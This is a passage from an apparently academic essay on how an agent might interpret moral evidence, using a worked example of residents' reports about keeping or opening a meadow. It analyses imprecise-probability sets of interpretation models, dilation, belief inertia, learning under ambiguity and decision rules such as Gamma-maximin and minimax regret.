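Moral philosophers have long disagreed about how to treat moral evidence, and their positions can supply models for the set. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls gave a special role to considered judgements, the ones people make in conditions that favour good judgement. He set aside judgements that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. An interpretation model based on this view treats calm, disinterested reports much as the literal model does, and treats other reports more like noise. A report from a resident who owns the land next to the meadow would count for little. But somebody has to decide which conditions distort judgement, and anger at an injustice might be a sign that a person sees it clearly.

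Debunking accounts discount intuitions because of where they come from. Many people think it is acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Joshua Greene, in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), argued that emotional responses produce judgements like the one against pushing. Peter Singer, in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), argued that such responses evolved when violence was always up close, and that how a death comes about has no moral importance in itself. On an interpretation model like this, people would have the intuition against pushing whether or not pushing was wrong, so that intuition is not evidence either way, while other intuitions keep their usual weight.

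Selim Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that the brain research contributes little to such arguments. They depend on the claim that whatever triggers the emotional response is morally irrelevant, and philosophers reach this claim by ordinary moral reflection. If Berker is right, the agent can't list a debunking model as a neutral finding of psychology, because the model already depends on a moral judgment about what matters.

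Testimony also raises the question of how much weight to give agreement. On the literal model, three independent reports of "keep" raise the posterior of K to 0.999. On a model where two of the residents copied the third, the posterior stays at 0.9. Both models could go on the list, and here evidence can help to choose between them. Three reports of "keep" have a probability of 0.365 if the residents report independently, but 0.5 if two of them copy. Unanimity is therefore evidence of copying as well as evidence for K.

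A person's own feelings are another candidate. The online essay *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* proposes that we learn about our values from felt reward, meaning roughly the brain's signals of pleasure and disgust. In its example, someone tries escamoles for the first time, enjoys them and concludes that they are good. She then hears that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted and lowers her opinion. When she hears that they are healthy, she raises it again without any new feeling, because she already values health. On reflection, she decides that a built-in aversion to insects would have caused the disgust anyway, so she partly discounts it.

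By Bayesian reasoning, if she would be about equally likely to feel disgust at eating insects whatever her values were, the disgust is weak evidence about those values. The essay classifies the aversion as interference, but another person might say that avoiding disgusting food is one of her values. This choice is much like Singer's about the footbridge. The essay's reasoning also concerns what a person values, so someone who thinks that moral truth is independent of anyone's psychology would need a further argument before using it.

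### Omitting the right model and including every mirror

A set protects the agent only against the mistakes that its members represent. Suppose the agent lists the literal and noise models but omits the contrary model, and that the contrary model is correct and O is true. On average, seven out of ten residents will then say "keep". After seven reports of "keep" and three of "open", the posterior of K is 0.9998 on the literal model and 0.5 on the noise model, so neither gives the agent any reason to open the meadow. On the contrary model, the posterior of K is about 0.03 and opening is clearly the better act. The agent may think it is safe not to open the meadow because its models don't disagree about this, but they don't disagree only because it omitted the contrary model.

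A set that contains the mirror of each of its members, as a set of every possible model would, can't be used to learn which way the evidence points. With a prior of 0.5, whenever one member has a posterior of p for K, its mirror has 1 − p. Three reports of "keep" give the literal model and its mirror posteriors of 0.999 and 0.001, and three reports of "open" would give the same two numbers in reverse. The individual posteriors become more extreme, but the set as a whole never favours K or O. Dropping the members that fit the reports badly does not help, because a model and its mirror fit equally well.

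Philosophers call a similar problem about priors belief inertia. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, objects to the view that someone with no evidence about a claim should represent her confidence in it with a set of probabilities covering the whole interval from 0 to 1. Suppose the claim is that every marble in an urn is green, and she draws only green marbles. A member of the set that starts at 0 will stay at 0, one that starts at 1 will stay at 1, and those in between will still fill the gap, so the range stays the same however many marbles she draws.

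According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statistician Peter Walley was not troubled by this, because he thought a completely uninformative set fairly described complete ignorance and nobody should expect it to be useful in practice. A set that makes nearly minimal assumptions can still lead to reasonable conclusions.

The agent therefore has to leave some priors out of the set. According to *Vague Credence* (Lyon, 2015), starting from a narrower interval allows learning only if the set also excludes "anti-inductive" priors, on which a run of green marbles is a reason to expect a different color. A mirror model reverses moral evidence in the same way. To exclude it, the agent has to assume that people's reports, choices or feelings are more often right than wrong, at least on some questions. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that no observation could supply this kind of normative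 assumption.

### Deciding on membership instead of weights

The case for using a set of models is that it requires less of the agent than a prior does. The agent can include the contrary model if it believes only that people might be bargaining, whereas choosing between keeping and opening with a single prior requires it to decide whether bargaining is more than twice as likely as literal reporting. Two people who disagree about how likely each model is could still agree on which models to include.

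Levi and Walley both thought that thin evidence could make exact numbers inappropriate. Levi stressed that a person who is clear about her own state of mind might still refuse to give a number because she judges that any number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". Lyon describes a more general principle behind this view, which is that a person's confidence should match the character of her evidence. If an urn contains 30 black balls and 70 that are red or blue in unknown proportions, her confidence in drawing black should be 0.3, while her confidence in drawing blue should be the whole range from 0 to 0.7. Lyon finds the principle plausible, though he knows of no argument for or against it.

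The weights of the meadow models seem an especially good case for it, since the report provides no evidence about them.

Carr (2019) objects in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* that sets are just as arbitrary as precise numbers. In an example she takes from the philosopher Adam Elga, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag. It seems foolish to have a confidence of exactly 0.44 that the next object will be toothpaste, but it is no easier to justify an interval from 0.2 to 0.8 over one from 0.2 to 0.80001. A defender of sets could say that both intervals are reasonable, but then a defender of precise numbers could say the same about 0.44 and 0.45. The defender of sets could instead choose the interval from 0 to 1, but would then have to be equally noncommittal about almost everything.

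Carr adds that Walley more or less concedes the point. Walley distinguished between a set that only partly describes someone's beliefs and one that describes them completely, and he wrote that the complete kind requires "the same kind of precise discriminations as the Bayesian theory".

Where the designer sets the boundaries of the set can affect what the agent does. On the contrary model, keeping the meadow is worth 3, less than the 4 for waiting. If the designer had set the chance of the report "keep" at 0.45 instead of 0.3 when K is true, and at 0.55 when O is true, keeping would have been worth 4.5. An agent that judges its options by the worst model in its set would compare these values, so the choice between 0.3 and 0.45 could decide whether it puts up the fence. Nothing in the report "keep" supports one number over the other.

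Which models belong in the set also depends on values, though less obviously than their weights do. Suspecting that residents are bargaining involves a view about what they want, just as a debunking model involves a view about what matters. The size of the set can also reflect what a person cares about. *Imprecise Epistemic Values and Imprecise Credences* argues, following William James, that rational people can care about truth in many ways. James contrasted the wish to believe truths with the wish to avoid errors. A designer who mainly wants to avoid errors has reason to include more models than one who is eager to reach a conclusion.

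So the circularity remains, but the agent's prior judgements can be coarser. The agent has to decide which ways of reading people are possible and how extreme each one could be. Including an unnecessary model may make it too cautious, while leaving out a correct one may make it confidently wrong.

### A prior over the members

Letting models belong to the set by degrees would soften its boundaries, so that far-fetched models count for less. Carr argues that this turns the set back into a precise prior. Once every distribution has a degree of membership, the set is unnecessary, since the agent can give zero to anything it rules out. The degrees also look very much like the agent's confidence that each distribution is the one its evidence supports. She concludes that someone with unclear evidence can have precise confidence in a claim and be uncertain whether that confidence is rational.

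*Representing credal imprecision* (Lassiter 2020) defends hierarchical Bayesian models, in which a prior over an unknown feature of the world generates the probabilities of particular events. These models can represent the difference between ignorance and well-supported doubt. Suppose someone thinks every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. Her confidence in heads is 0.5, and one toss that lands heads raises it to 0.67. If she had already seen 100 heads and 100 tails, her confidence would also be 0.5, but another head would raise it only to about 0.502. A single prior therefore captures both her confidence and how easily new evidence would change it. It also lets her learn from a starting point of ignorance, which a set of every possible prior would not.

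The meadow is harder than the coin because the agent never finds out whether a report was true. Let r be the chance that a resident reports what is right, and assume it is the same for every resident. The literal model has an r of 0.9, the noise model 0.5 and the contrary model 0.3. If the agent gives every r from 0 to 1 equal weight, each value has a mirror of equal weight, and its confidence in K stays at 0.5 however many residents say "keep". If the weight rises in proportion to r, so that the average r is two thirds, then after n reports of "keep" and none of "open":

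P(K after n reports of "keep") = (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The answer is 0.67 after one report and 0.91 after nine. If the weight instead falls as r rises, in the reverse pattern, the answer is 1 ÷ (n + 2), or 0.09 after nine reports. What the agent learns about the meadow depends entirely on which way its prior leaned. Lassiter accepts that learning requires assumptions, and that precise models still commit people to very specific ways of learning that their evidence may not justify.

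A hierarchical prior also can't reproduce everything a set allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if an agent averages the members of its set and acts on the result, it is an ordinary agent with a single prior. For any confidence p in K, keeping the meadow is worth 10 × p and opening it is worth 10 × (1 − p), so the better of the two is always worth at least 5. The fence is worth 4, so no agent with a single prior would put it up, however uncertain it was about the models. An agent with a set might put it up, because keeping the meadow could be worth as little as 3 and opening it as little as 1. Whether putting up the fence is wise or too cautious is a separate question.

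An agent can also take a position between exact weights and none. It might judge only that literal reporting is at least as likely as bargaining, and then consider every set of weights that fits this judgement. All of them give K a confidence of at least 0.5, so keeping is never worse than opening. The judgement is a much weaker claim than any particular set of weights, but it still has to come from somewhere other than the report.

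Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed something similar in 1982. In their theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its appendix, a person ranks the members of her set by reliability, without needing to assign numbers, and ignores those below a threshold. They illustrate it with three tennis matches. In the first, she knows the players are evenly matched. In the second, she knows nothing about them. In the third, she knows they are badly matched but not which is better. She might give the player who serves first a 0.5 chance of winning in each match, but probabilities near 0.5 are the most reliable for the even match, while those near 0 and 1 are the most reliable for the uneven one. In the meadow example, dropping the contrary model would favour keeping the meadow, so the agent would have to justify a threshold that excluded it.

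Lyon found some experimental support for using ranges and single numbers together. He asked 350 people 30 questions about future events, and had them give a best guess, a lower probability and an upper probability for each. He then gave more weight to the best guesses of people with narrower ranges. Compared with a simple average, this reduced the group's error by about 4% on one measure and 7.6% on another, so the ranges contained useful information that the best guesses lacked. But the questions were about events such as the Academy Awards, where the answers soon became known. Nobody can check in the same way whether people who are sure how to interpret moral evidence are more often right.

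### Uncertainty about the set itself

If an agent can be unsure which prior is right, it can also be unsure which set of priors is right. It could keep a set of sets, then a set of those, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that an agent should add levels of uncertainty only as far as its problem requires, just as someone who models the tides has to include the Moon but can leave out Venus. This is reasonable advice about complexity, but it doesn't settle which models belong in the set at the level where the agent stops.

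Hibshman and Weninger (2021) explore what happens if the agent keeps adding levels of confidence. They define higher-order credal sets, which contain confidences about confidences, and show how to update them. They conjecture that if these sets include every possible probability function, the confidences at the highest level approach a uniform distribution over the original set. Their simulations support the conjecture, but they have not proved it. If they are right, an agent that starts by refusing to weight its models could end up weighting them evenly.

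Weighting models evenly gives results that depend on which models are in the set. With equal weights on the three meadow models, the agent keeps the meadow. But if it lists three nearly identical versions of the contrary model, they get a combined weight of 0.6, enough to make it open the meadow. Hibshman and Weninger define uniformity by how far apart the distributions are, which may reduce this effect because near-duplicates are close together. A set without weights avoids the effect altogether, since listing a model twice adds nothing. But any method of weighting evenly takes for granted which models belong in the set.

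People who are unsure which moral theory to follow face a similar regress, because they may also be unsure which rule to use when theories conflict, and which rule to use for choosing among those rules. Philip Trammell, in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, shows that under certain conditions the successive levels converge, so that each act gets a definite value. Christian Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress*, argues that the regress can stop at a principle of rationality that applies to people whether or not they believe it. Trammell's conditions and Tarsney's principle are both premises that the uncertain person did not get from her evidence. An agent with a set of interpretation models also needs such a premise to determine which models it should take seriously.

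It may still matter whether the agent starts with a set or with arbitrary weights. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield argue in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily* that it can be rational to move from an imprecise state to a precise one without new evidence, but never the reverse. On their view, an agent that starts with a set could later settle on weights arbitrarily if it had to, but one that starts with arbitrary weights could not switch to a set just because it regretted them.

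## Updating the set when new evidence arrives

When new evidence arrives, the agent usually applies Bayes' rule separately under each model in its set, as it did with the first report about the meadow. This is called model-by-model updating. The agent drops a model only if the observation had probability zero under it, because Bayes' rule would then require dividing by zero. Neither report has probability zero under any of the three meadow models, so the agent keeps all three whatever the community says.

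Every member starts with a probability of 0.5 for K. After either report, the members' probabilities spread over a range that includes 0.5, from 0.3 to 0.9 after "keep" and from 0.1 to 0.7 after "open". This is called dilation. The agent can predict it in advance, and might even prefer not to hear the report.

More reports can make the disagreement worse. Suppose three residents all say "keep", and one model governs all three reports.

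| Interpretation model | Chance of three "keep" reports if K is true | Chance if O is true | Overall probability of the reports | Posterior of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.729 | 0.001 | 0.365 | 0.999 |
| Noise | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Contrary | 0.027 | 0.343 | 0.185 | 0.073 |

The range for K was 0.6 wide after one report and is about 0.93 wide after three. If the agent trusted the literal model and doubted only its own prior, the same three reports would narrow the range from 0.2–0.8 to 0.995–0.9997.

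### Whether dilation is a fault

The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that dilation shows something is wrong with using sets of probabilities at all. In his example, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone picks a proposition X that you know nothing about. He writes whichever of X and not-X is true on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side, and hides which side is heads. He tosses the coin and it lands with X facing up.

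Before you looked, your confidence in heads was 0.5. Now it equals your confidence in X, because the coin landed heads if X is true and tails if X is false. So if your set of probabilities for X covers everything from 0 to 1, your opinion about heads goes from exactly 0.5 to the whole interval. The same would have happened if not-X had landed face up. The coin is like a resident whose reports are either perfectly literal or perfectly reversed, and you have no idea which.

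Seeing X face up is irrelevant to whether the coin landed heads only for someone whose confidence in X is exactly 0.5. Anyone with a different confidence in X has a good reason to change their confidence in heads. White thought that seeing X should also be irrelevant if you know nothing about X, but the set includes all those other opinions. Similarly, in the meadow example, "keep" is irrelevant to K only on the noise model.

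White also appealed to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which roughly requires your confidence now to match the confidence you expect to have later. He argued that if you know your opinion about heads will soon cover the whole interval, it should already do so.

One reply is that each member of the set obeys the principle. On the literal model, the two reports are equally likely and lead to posteriors of 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5. The contrary model's posteriors of 0.3 and 0.7 also average 0.5. Another reply is that the agent's original opinion was less precise than it looked. The probability that K is true and the report is "keep" was 0.45 on the literal model, 0.25 on the noise model and 0.15 on the contrary model. The members already disagreed about how the report and the right answer were related, so hearing the report made them disagree about K.

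These replies seem to me to answer the charge that dilation creates doubt out of nothing.

But they do not make the agent any better informed, and some writers explain the trouble differently. Hart and Titelbaum (2015) suggest that White's example feels strange because you learn that two claims are either both true or both false, which is hard to reason about even with precise probabilities. Gong and Meng (2017) treat dilation as a sign of a badly posed statistical problem.

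With a single distribution, the possible posteriors always average back to the prior. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim 2026) shows what a set must look like for this to be true of the set as a whole, which is a version of the reflection principle. To average two sets of posteriors, one combines each member of the first with each member of the second. In the meadow example, combining the literal posterior after "keep" with the contrary posterior after "open" gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8. Combining the contrary posterior after "keep" with the literal one after "open" gives 0.2. The averages therefore range from 0.2 to 0.8, although the agent started at exactly 0.5.

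Lim considers sets whose members all assign the data the same probabilities, as the meadow models do for a single report. Under some technical conditions, the posteriors average back to the original set if and only if two things are true. The members must agree about everything the data could help to reveal, differing only over possibilities that the data can't distinguish. An opinion about one group of indistinguishable possibilities must also place no limit on opinions about another.

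In Lim's example, an official is considering a policy that has been studied elsewhere. Its effect there was either −2 or 2, with equal probability, and the local effect may differ from that by up to 1. The official also believes that the local effect is zero on average. This belief breaks Lim's condition because it ties the two cases together. If the study reveals the effect elsewhere with certainty, the worst expected local effect is −3 after one finding and 1 after the other. These average −1, yet before seeing the study's result the official was sure that the expected local effect was zero.

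Meeting Lim's condition avoids dilation, but it can also prevent the agent from learning anything about the meadow. Suppose the set contains only the literal model and its mirror. If the chance of "keep" is 0.9, either K is true and people are literal, or O is true and they mean the opposite. To meet the condition, the agent would have to leave open which of these is true, and separately leave open the same question for a community that mostly says "open". Its probability for K would then start as the whole interval from 0 to 1 and stay there after any number of reports.

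### Belief inertia

This failure to learn is belief inertia, the problem Rinard raised with her urn of green marbles. Walley accepted it as a consequence of complete ignorance. James Joyce, a philosopher who defends sets of probabilities, suggested in 2010 that the agent leave out extreme starting points, such as a confidence very close to 0 or 1. Aron Vallinder objected in 2018 that this is not enough.

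Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, explains the objection with a coin of unknown bias. Suppose that each member of the set learns from n tosses, of which h are heads, by this formula:

confidence that the next toss is heads = (γ × λ + h) ÷ (λ + n)

Here γ is the member's starting probability of heads, and λ measures how strongly that probability resists change. A member with a large λ updates as if many tosses had already been observed. Every member's probability ends up close to the coin's true bias if the tosses go on long enough.

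Suppose 70 of the first 100 tosses are heads. A member with a γ of 0.1 and a λ of 2 moves to 0.69, but one with the same γ and a λ of 10,000 moves only to 0.106. If the set has no upper limit on λ, some member will always have hardly moved. An agent that followed Joyce's advice and allowed only values of γ between 0.1 and 0.9 would still have a range from 0.1 to 0.9 after any number of tosses, even though every member updates on them.

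The remedy, which Bradley traces to Walley, is to limit λ instead. If λ is at most 2, the agent can allow every γ between 0 and 1 and still narrow its range to between 0.686 and 0.706 after 70 heads in 100 tosses. Castro and Hart (2019) argue that people who think evidence permits only one rational state of opinion can't exclude stubborn priors, because any limit would be arbitrary. Bradley replies that the limit can reflect how much risk of error the agent is willing to take. If so, two agents with the same evidence may learn at different speeds because they accept different levels of risk.

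The choice of interpretation models can also keep the bottom of the agent's range of probabilities for K from rising. Suppose the agent is sure that residents are right more often than not, and its set contains every model on which the chance of a correct report is above 0.5 and no higher than 0.9. Each of these models would make the agent nearly certain of K after enough reports of "keep". But however many reports arrive, on some models the chance is so close to 0.5 that the reports barely change the probability of K, so the bottom of the range stays at 0.5. If the agent includes only models on which the chance is at least 0.6, ten reports of "keep" raise the bottom of the range to 0.98.

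### Dropping models that fit badly

An agent can also keep a generous set at first and discard members that turn out to explain the evidence badly. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, developed a model of this kind for economics. It has four ingredients:

- The parameter θ is a fixed feature of the world that the agent hopes to learn. In the meadow example, it is whether K or O is true.
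- The set of priors contains the agent's possible starting opinions about θ. Here there is only one, with a probability of 0.5 for each hypothesis.
- The set of likelihoods contains the possible links between θ and the signals. Here these are the literal, noise and contrary models.
- The threshold α, which is above 0 and at most 1, determines how readily the agent discards explanations.

A theory, in this model, is one prior together with one likelihood for each signal received so far. If ℓ₁ is the likelihood for the first signal s₁, and so on, the theory gives the whole sequence this probability:

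P(signals) = sum over θ of prior(θ) × ℓ₁(s₁ given θ) × … × ℓₜ(sₜ given θ)

The agent keeps a theory if its P(signals) is at least α times the highest P(signals) of any theory, and applies Bayes' rule to each theory it keeps. If α is 1, the agent keeps only the best-fitting theories. After each new signal, it retests every theory on all the signals so far, so it can readmit one that it rejected earlier. With one prior and one likelihood, this reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

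If α is 0.4 in the earlier example, where one model governs all three reports of "keep", the literal model fits best, with a probability of 0.365, and a model needs at least 0.4 × 0.365 = 0.146 to survive. This rules out the noise model, at 0.125, but not the contrary model, at 0.185. The test therefore removes the agent's moderate posterior for K and leaves the two extremes, 0.999 and 0.073.

If α is 0.34 or below, the agent keeps all three models. If α is above about 0.51, it keeps only the literal model and becomes almost certain of K. An agent with a precise prior that gave the models equal weight would have moved more gradually, to a confidence of 0.65 in K. Epstein and Schneider treat α as the agent's willingness to reconsider its past evidence, so the three reports do not determine what α should be.

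### When the right interpretation can change

So far, the same model has applied to every report. Epstein and Schneider allow the likelihood to change from signal to signal, and they use urns to explain why.

In one scenario, an urn contains five balls. A coin toss decides whether one of them, the coin ball, is black or white. The other four include at least one of each colour, but the agent knows nothing else about them. Each time it draws a ball, it notes the colour and puts the ball back. Since the urn stays the same, the agent can expect to learn its contents. In another scenario, the coin ball stays the same, but before every draw a new administrator, who knows nothing about earlier urns, replaces the other four balls. The agent can still try to learn the coin ball's colour, but it has no reason to think that past draws will help it predict what the next administrator will do.

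A community whose residents have different motives is more like the changing urns. One resident may be sincere and the next may be bargaining, so learning the first resident's motives may help little in judging the second's.

After one black draw from the changing urns, the probability that the coin ball is black lies between 0.57 and 0.67. After one white draw, it lies between 0.33 and 0.43. The agent started at 0.5, so its opinion has become less precise, but this is not dilation because neither range contains 0.5. Whatever the administrator does, a black draw is more likely if the coin ball is black, so the agent knows which way the evidence points but is unsure how strong it is. In the meadow example, the contrary model makes the direction uncertain too.

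The range for the urns can widen as the sequence of draws gets longer. Epstein and Schneider calculate that after five draws, three of them black, an agent with an α of 0.1 gives the coin ball a probability between 0.4 and 0.8 of being black. When they add more draws and keep three fifths of them black, the range for an agent with an α of 0.001 grows between the 5th draw and the 20th, because a longer sequence allows more extreme explanations. One such explanation is that every black ball came from an urn with only one other black ball, which would be strong evidence that the coin ball is black. As the draws continue, such explanations require too many coincidences, so the agent discards them and the range narrows again.

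In the meadow example, there are 27 ways to assign the three models to three reports of "keep". With an α of 0.4, five of them remain: all three reports are literal, two are literal and one is noise (in any of three orders), or all three are contrary. The range for K is still 0.073 to 0.999. An assignment with one noise report and two contrary ones has a probability of 0.145 and is narrowly excluded.

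The change matters more when one resident says "keep" and another says "open". As before, allowing each resident a separate model widens the range for K from a single point to the interval between 0.05 and 0.95, and the test doesn't narrow it. The theory that both residents are literal has a probability of only 0.09, while each of the two theories that one is literal and the other contrary has a probability of 0.33. With an α of 0.4, the agent rejects the theory that both are literal and keeps the two in which it believes one resident and reverses what the other says.

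### What the agent learns in the long run

Epstein and Schneider prove that, under certain conditions, the agent eventually becomes certain of one value of θ. There must be finitely many possible values, and the share of each kind of signal must converge over time. At least one prior must give the value the agent settles on a positive probability, and every prior that does so must give it at least some fixed minimum.

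The most important condition is identification. For each θ, the agent looks for the most favourable explanation of the signals, choosing whichever likelihood makes each kind of signal most probable. If φ(s) is the long-run share of signal s, the score for θ is:

H(θ) = sum over s of φ(s) × log of the highest ℓ(s given θ) in the set

The theorem requires one value of θ to score higher than all the others. The posteriors from every surviving theory then converge on that value. The threshold α, provided it is above zero, affects only how quickly they converge. The agent remains uncertain about future signals, however, because any likelihood in the set could apply to the next one.

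In the meadow example, the most favourable explanation if K is true is that everyone who says "keep" is literal, with a chance of 0.9, and everyone who says "open" is contrary, with a chance of 0.7. If O is true, these figures change places. With φ as the share of "keep" reports, the scores are:

H(K) = φ × log 0.9 + (1 − φ) × log 0.7

H(O) = φ × log 0.7 + (1 − φ) × log 0.9

K scores higher when more than half the reports are "keep", and O scores higher when fewer than half are. If the agent adds the mirror of the literal model to its set, it can assign every report a probability of 0.9 under either hypothesis. Both scores are then log 0.9 whatever people say, so identification fails and the theorem no longer applies.

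Even where the theorem applies, the agent may become certain of something false. Suppose again that the contrary model is correct and O is true, so that about 70% of residents say "keep". K scores higher, so the agent becomes certain of it. The agent discards the correct model, which is in its set, because a mixture of literal and contrary reports fits better. The agent can make the same mistake with the urns. If the coin ball is white and every administrator happens to put in three black balls, three fifths of the draws will be black, and the agent will conclude that the coin ball is black.

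An agent that assumed a single model for the whole community would do better in this case than one that let the model change between reports. Seven reports of "keep" and three of "open" have a probability of about 0.00115 under the contrary model, 0.00098 under the noise model and 0.00024 under the literal model. With an α of 0.4, the single-model agent drops the literal model and is left with posteriors for K of 0.5 under the noise model and 0.03 under the contrary model. With the same reports and α, an agent that lets the model change keeps only theories on which K has a probability above 0.999.

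The extra freedom does harm here because the agent can choose an explanation for each report after hearing it. The literal model is also more extreme than the contrary one, so the best explanations favour whatever the majority says. If the designer had made the contrary model the more extreme one, the agent would have become certain of the opposite. The designer's choice of models, and of how extreme to make them, therefore still affects the result even after unlimited evidence.

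Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that their model takes as given which features of the world the agent can learn and which it can't. They also say they have no set of basic principles that implies their rule, and they defend the rule as a plausible account of how people think in complicated situations.

### An experiment with ambiguous signals

Epstein and Halevy (2019), in *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, tested in a laboratory how people respond when they don't know how informative a signal is. Participants could win $20 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. The urn was equally likely to hold nine red balls and one black or nine black and one red. Each participant picked a colour, then chose repeatedly between this bet and lotteries with known odds. These choices showed what chance of winning a lottery had to offer for the participant to consider it as good as the bet.

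The participants then learned about a second urn, which had the same contents as the first plus some extra balls, half of them red and half black. A ball drawn from the second urn was a signal about the first. For 68 people, the second urn had five extra balls of each colour, so they could in principle work out how informative the signal was. For the other 86, it had either no extra balls or 45 of each colour, and nobody told them how likely each possibility was. A red signal should raise confidence in red from 0.5 to 0.82 if there were no extra balls, but only to 0.53 if there were 45 of each colour.

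Participants valued their bets again for each colour of signal. Since the two colours were equally likely, a Bayesian's two new values should average to the original one. Epstein and Halevy counted people as approximately Bayesian if the average was within 2.5 percentage points of the original value. 47% of those with the clear signal and 31% of those with the ambiguous one met this standard.

Many people also made the more basic mistake of changing a valuation in the wrong direction (42% of the ambiguous group and 31% of the clear group). When Epstein and Halevy left out everyone who did this or chose inconsistently between lotteries, 44 people remained in the clear group and 48 in the ambiguous one. Among them, 64% of the clear group and 40% of the ambiguous group were approximately Bayesian, so confusion alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

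The remaining participants departed from Bayes' rule in different ways. With the ambiguous signal, the average of the two new values was too low for 27% of them and too high for 33%, compared with 14% and 23% with the clear signal. A person who always assumed the interpretation least favourable to her bet would treat good news as weak and bad news as strong. Starting from 0.5, she would value the bet at 0.53 after a favourable signal and 0.18 after an unfavourable one, an average of about 0.36. Someone who always assumed the most favourable interpretation would value it at 0.82 and 0.47, an average of about 0.64.

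The experiment is therefore evidence that uncertainty about how to interpret a signal changes how people update, but not that it makes most of them cautious. Participants were also uncertain only about how strong a signal was. A red ball was never evidence for black, so they did not face anything like the contrary model.

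## Rules for choosing an act from a set

After the report "keep", the agent has three expected values for each act and no weights for averaging them. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation. Some lead to a single act, while others only rule acts out.

### The rules applied to the meadow

In the formulas below, E(a under m) is the expected value of act a on interpretation model m.

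An agent that follows Gamma-maximin compares acts by their lower expectations. (Gamma is a statistician's symbol for a set of distributions.)

choose the act a with the highest value of: min over m of E(a under m)

The lowest value is 3 for keeping the meadow, 1 for opening it and 4 for waiting. Waiting has the highest of these, so the agent puts up the fence and waits. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares this rule to a game against an opponent who picks the probabilities that hurt the agent most.

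Under minimax regret, the agent looks at how far each act falls short of the best one available on the same model:

regret(a under m) = [max over b of E(b under m)] − E(a under m)

choose the act a with the lowest value of: max over m of regret(a under m)

The best available act is worth 9 on the literal model, 5 on the noise model and 7 on the contrary model. Keeping falls short of these values by 0, 0 and 4; opening by 8, 0 and 0; and waiting by 5, 1 and 3. The largest regret is therefore 4 for keeping, 8 for opening and 5 for waiting, so the agent keeps the meadow.

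An act is E-admissible if it is best under at least one member of the set:

a is E-admissible if, for some m, E(a under m) ≥ E(b under m) for every b

Keeping is best on the literal model, opening is best on the contrary model, and the two tie on the noise model. Waiting is not best on any of these models or on any weighted average of them.

An act is maximal if no single alternative beats it under every member:

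a is maximal if there is no b with E(b under m) > E(a under m) for every m

All three acts pass this test. Waiting passes because it is better than keeping under the contrary model and better than opening under the literal model. To be E-admissible, it would have to be at least as good as both other acts under the same model.

| Rule | Keep | Open | Wait | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
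| Gamma-maximin (lowest expected value) | 3 | 1 | 4 | Wait |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 4 | 8 | 5 | Keep |
| E-admissibility | Yes | Yes | No | Keep or open |
| Maximality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Any of the three |
| Single prior with equal weights (expected value) | 5.67 | 4.33 | 4 | Keep |

Troffaes proves that every E-admissible act and every Gamma-maximin choice is also maximal. Every minimax-regret choice is maximal too, because an act that does worse than another under every model also has more regret under every model.

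Whether Gamma-maximin and minimax regret conflict depends on how good the fence is. A Gamma-maximin agent waits whenever waiting is worth more than 3, but a minimax-regret agent waits only if waiting is worth more than 5.

The agent's choice also depends on what it takes the worst case over. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (Hyafil and Boutilier, 2012) describes a system that acts for a user and knows only that her utility function lies in some set. The paper defines regret for each possible utility function, without using probabilities. If the meadow agent did this, it would consider K and O directly. Keeping and opening could each fall short by 10, and waiting by at most 6, so the agent would wait. It would also wait if the report had been "open", or if there had been no report. If the agent takes regret over interpretation models instead,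 the evidence can affect its choice.

### Choosing at random

The agent might also toss a coin to decide between keeping and opening. If it keeps the meadow with probability q, the plan is worth 1 + 8q on the literal model, 5 on the noise model and 7 − 4q on the contrary model. With a fair coin (q = 0.5), the plan is worth 5 on all three. A Gamma-maximin agent would therefore prefer the fair coin toss to the fence.

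The regret of a mix is 8 × (1 − q) on the literal model, 0 on the noise model and 4q on the contrary model. The maximum regret is lowest when q is two thirds, where it is about 2.67, compared with 4 for keeping the meadow.

Waiting also stops being maximal, because the even mix is better under every model. Troffaes argues against maximality with a similar example, in which the probability that a coin lands heads is between 0.28 and 0.7, and one maximal option pays 2.35 either way. Choosing randomly between two other options, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, has an expected payoff of 2.4 either way. No mix can beat an E-admissible act under every model, because the act is already best under one of them.

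The case for the fence therefore depends on whether the agent can randomise and commit itself to the result. Once the coin has come up for opening, the lower expectation of going ahead is 1, and a Gamma-maximin agent would rather put up the fence for 4. If it expects to reconsider in this way, it can't count on the 5.

The calculation also assumes that the same model is correct however the coin lands. This seems right for the meadow, since the toss does not affect why the residents said "keep". If the agent instead worked out a separate worst case for each result of the toss, the mix would be worth only 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.

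Finally, tossing the coin must not itself do moral harm. Residents might reasonably object to a public body settling their dispute by chance. If that offence does more than 1 unit of harm, waiting is again the safer choice. The agent could sometimes avoid the problem by keeping half of the meadow and opening the rest. That split is also worth 5 if value is proportional to area, but not if the meadow matters because of a bird that needs all of it.

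### Axioms for Gamma-maximin and minimax regret

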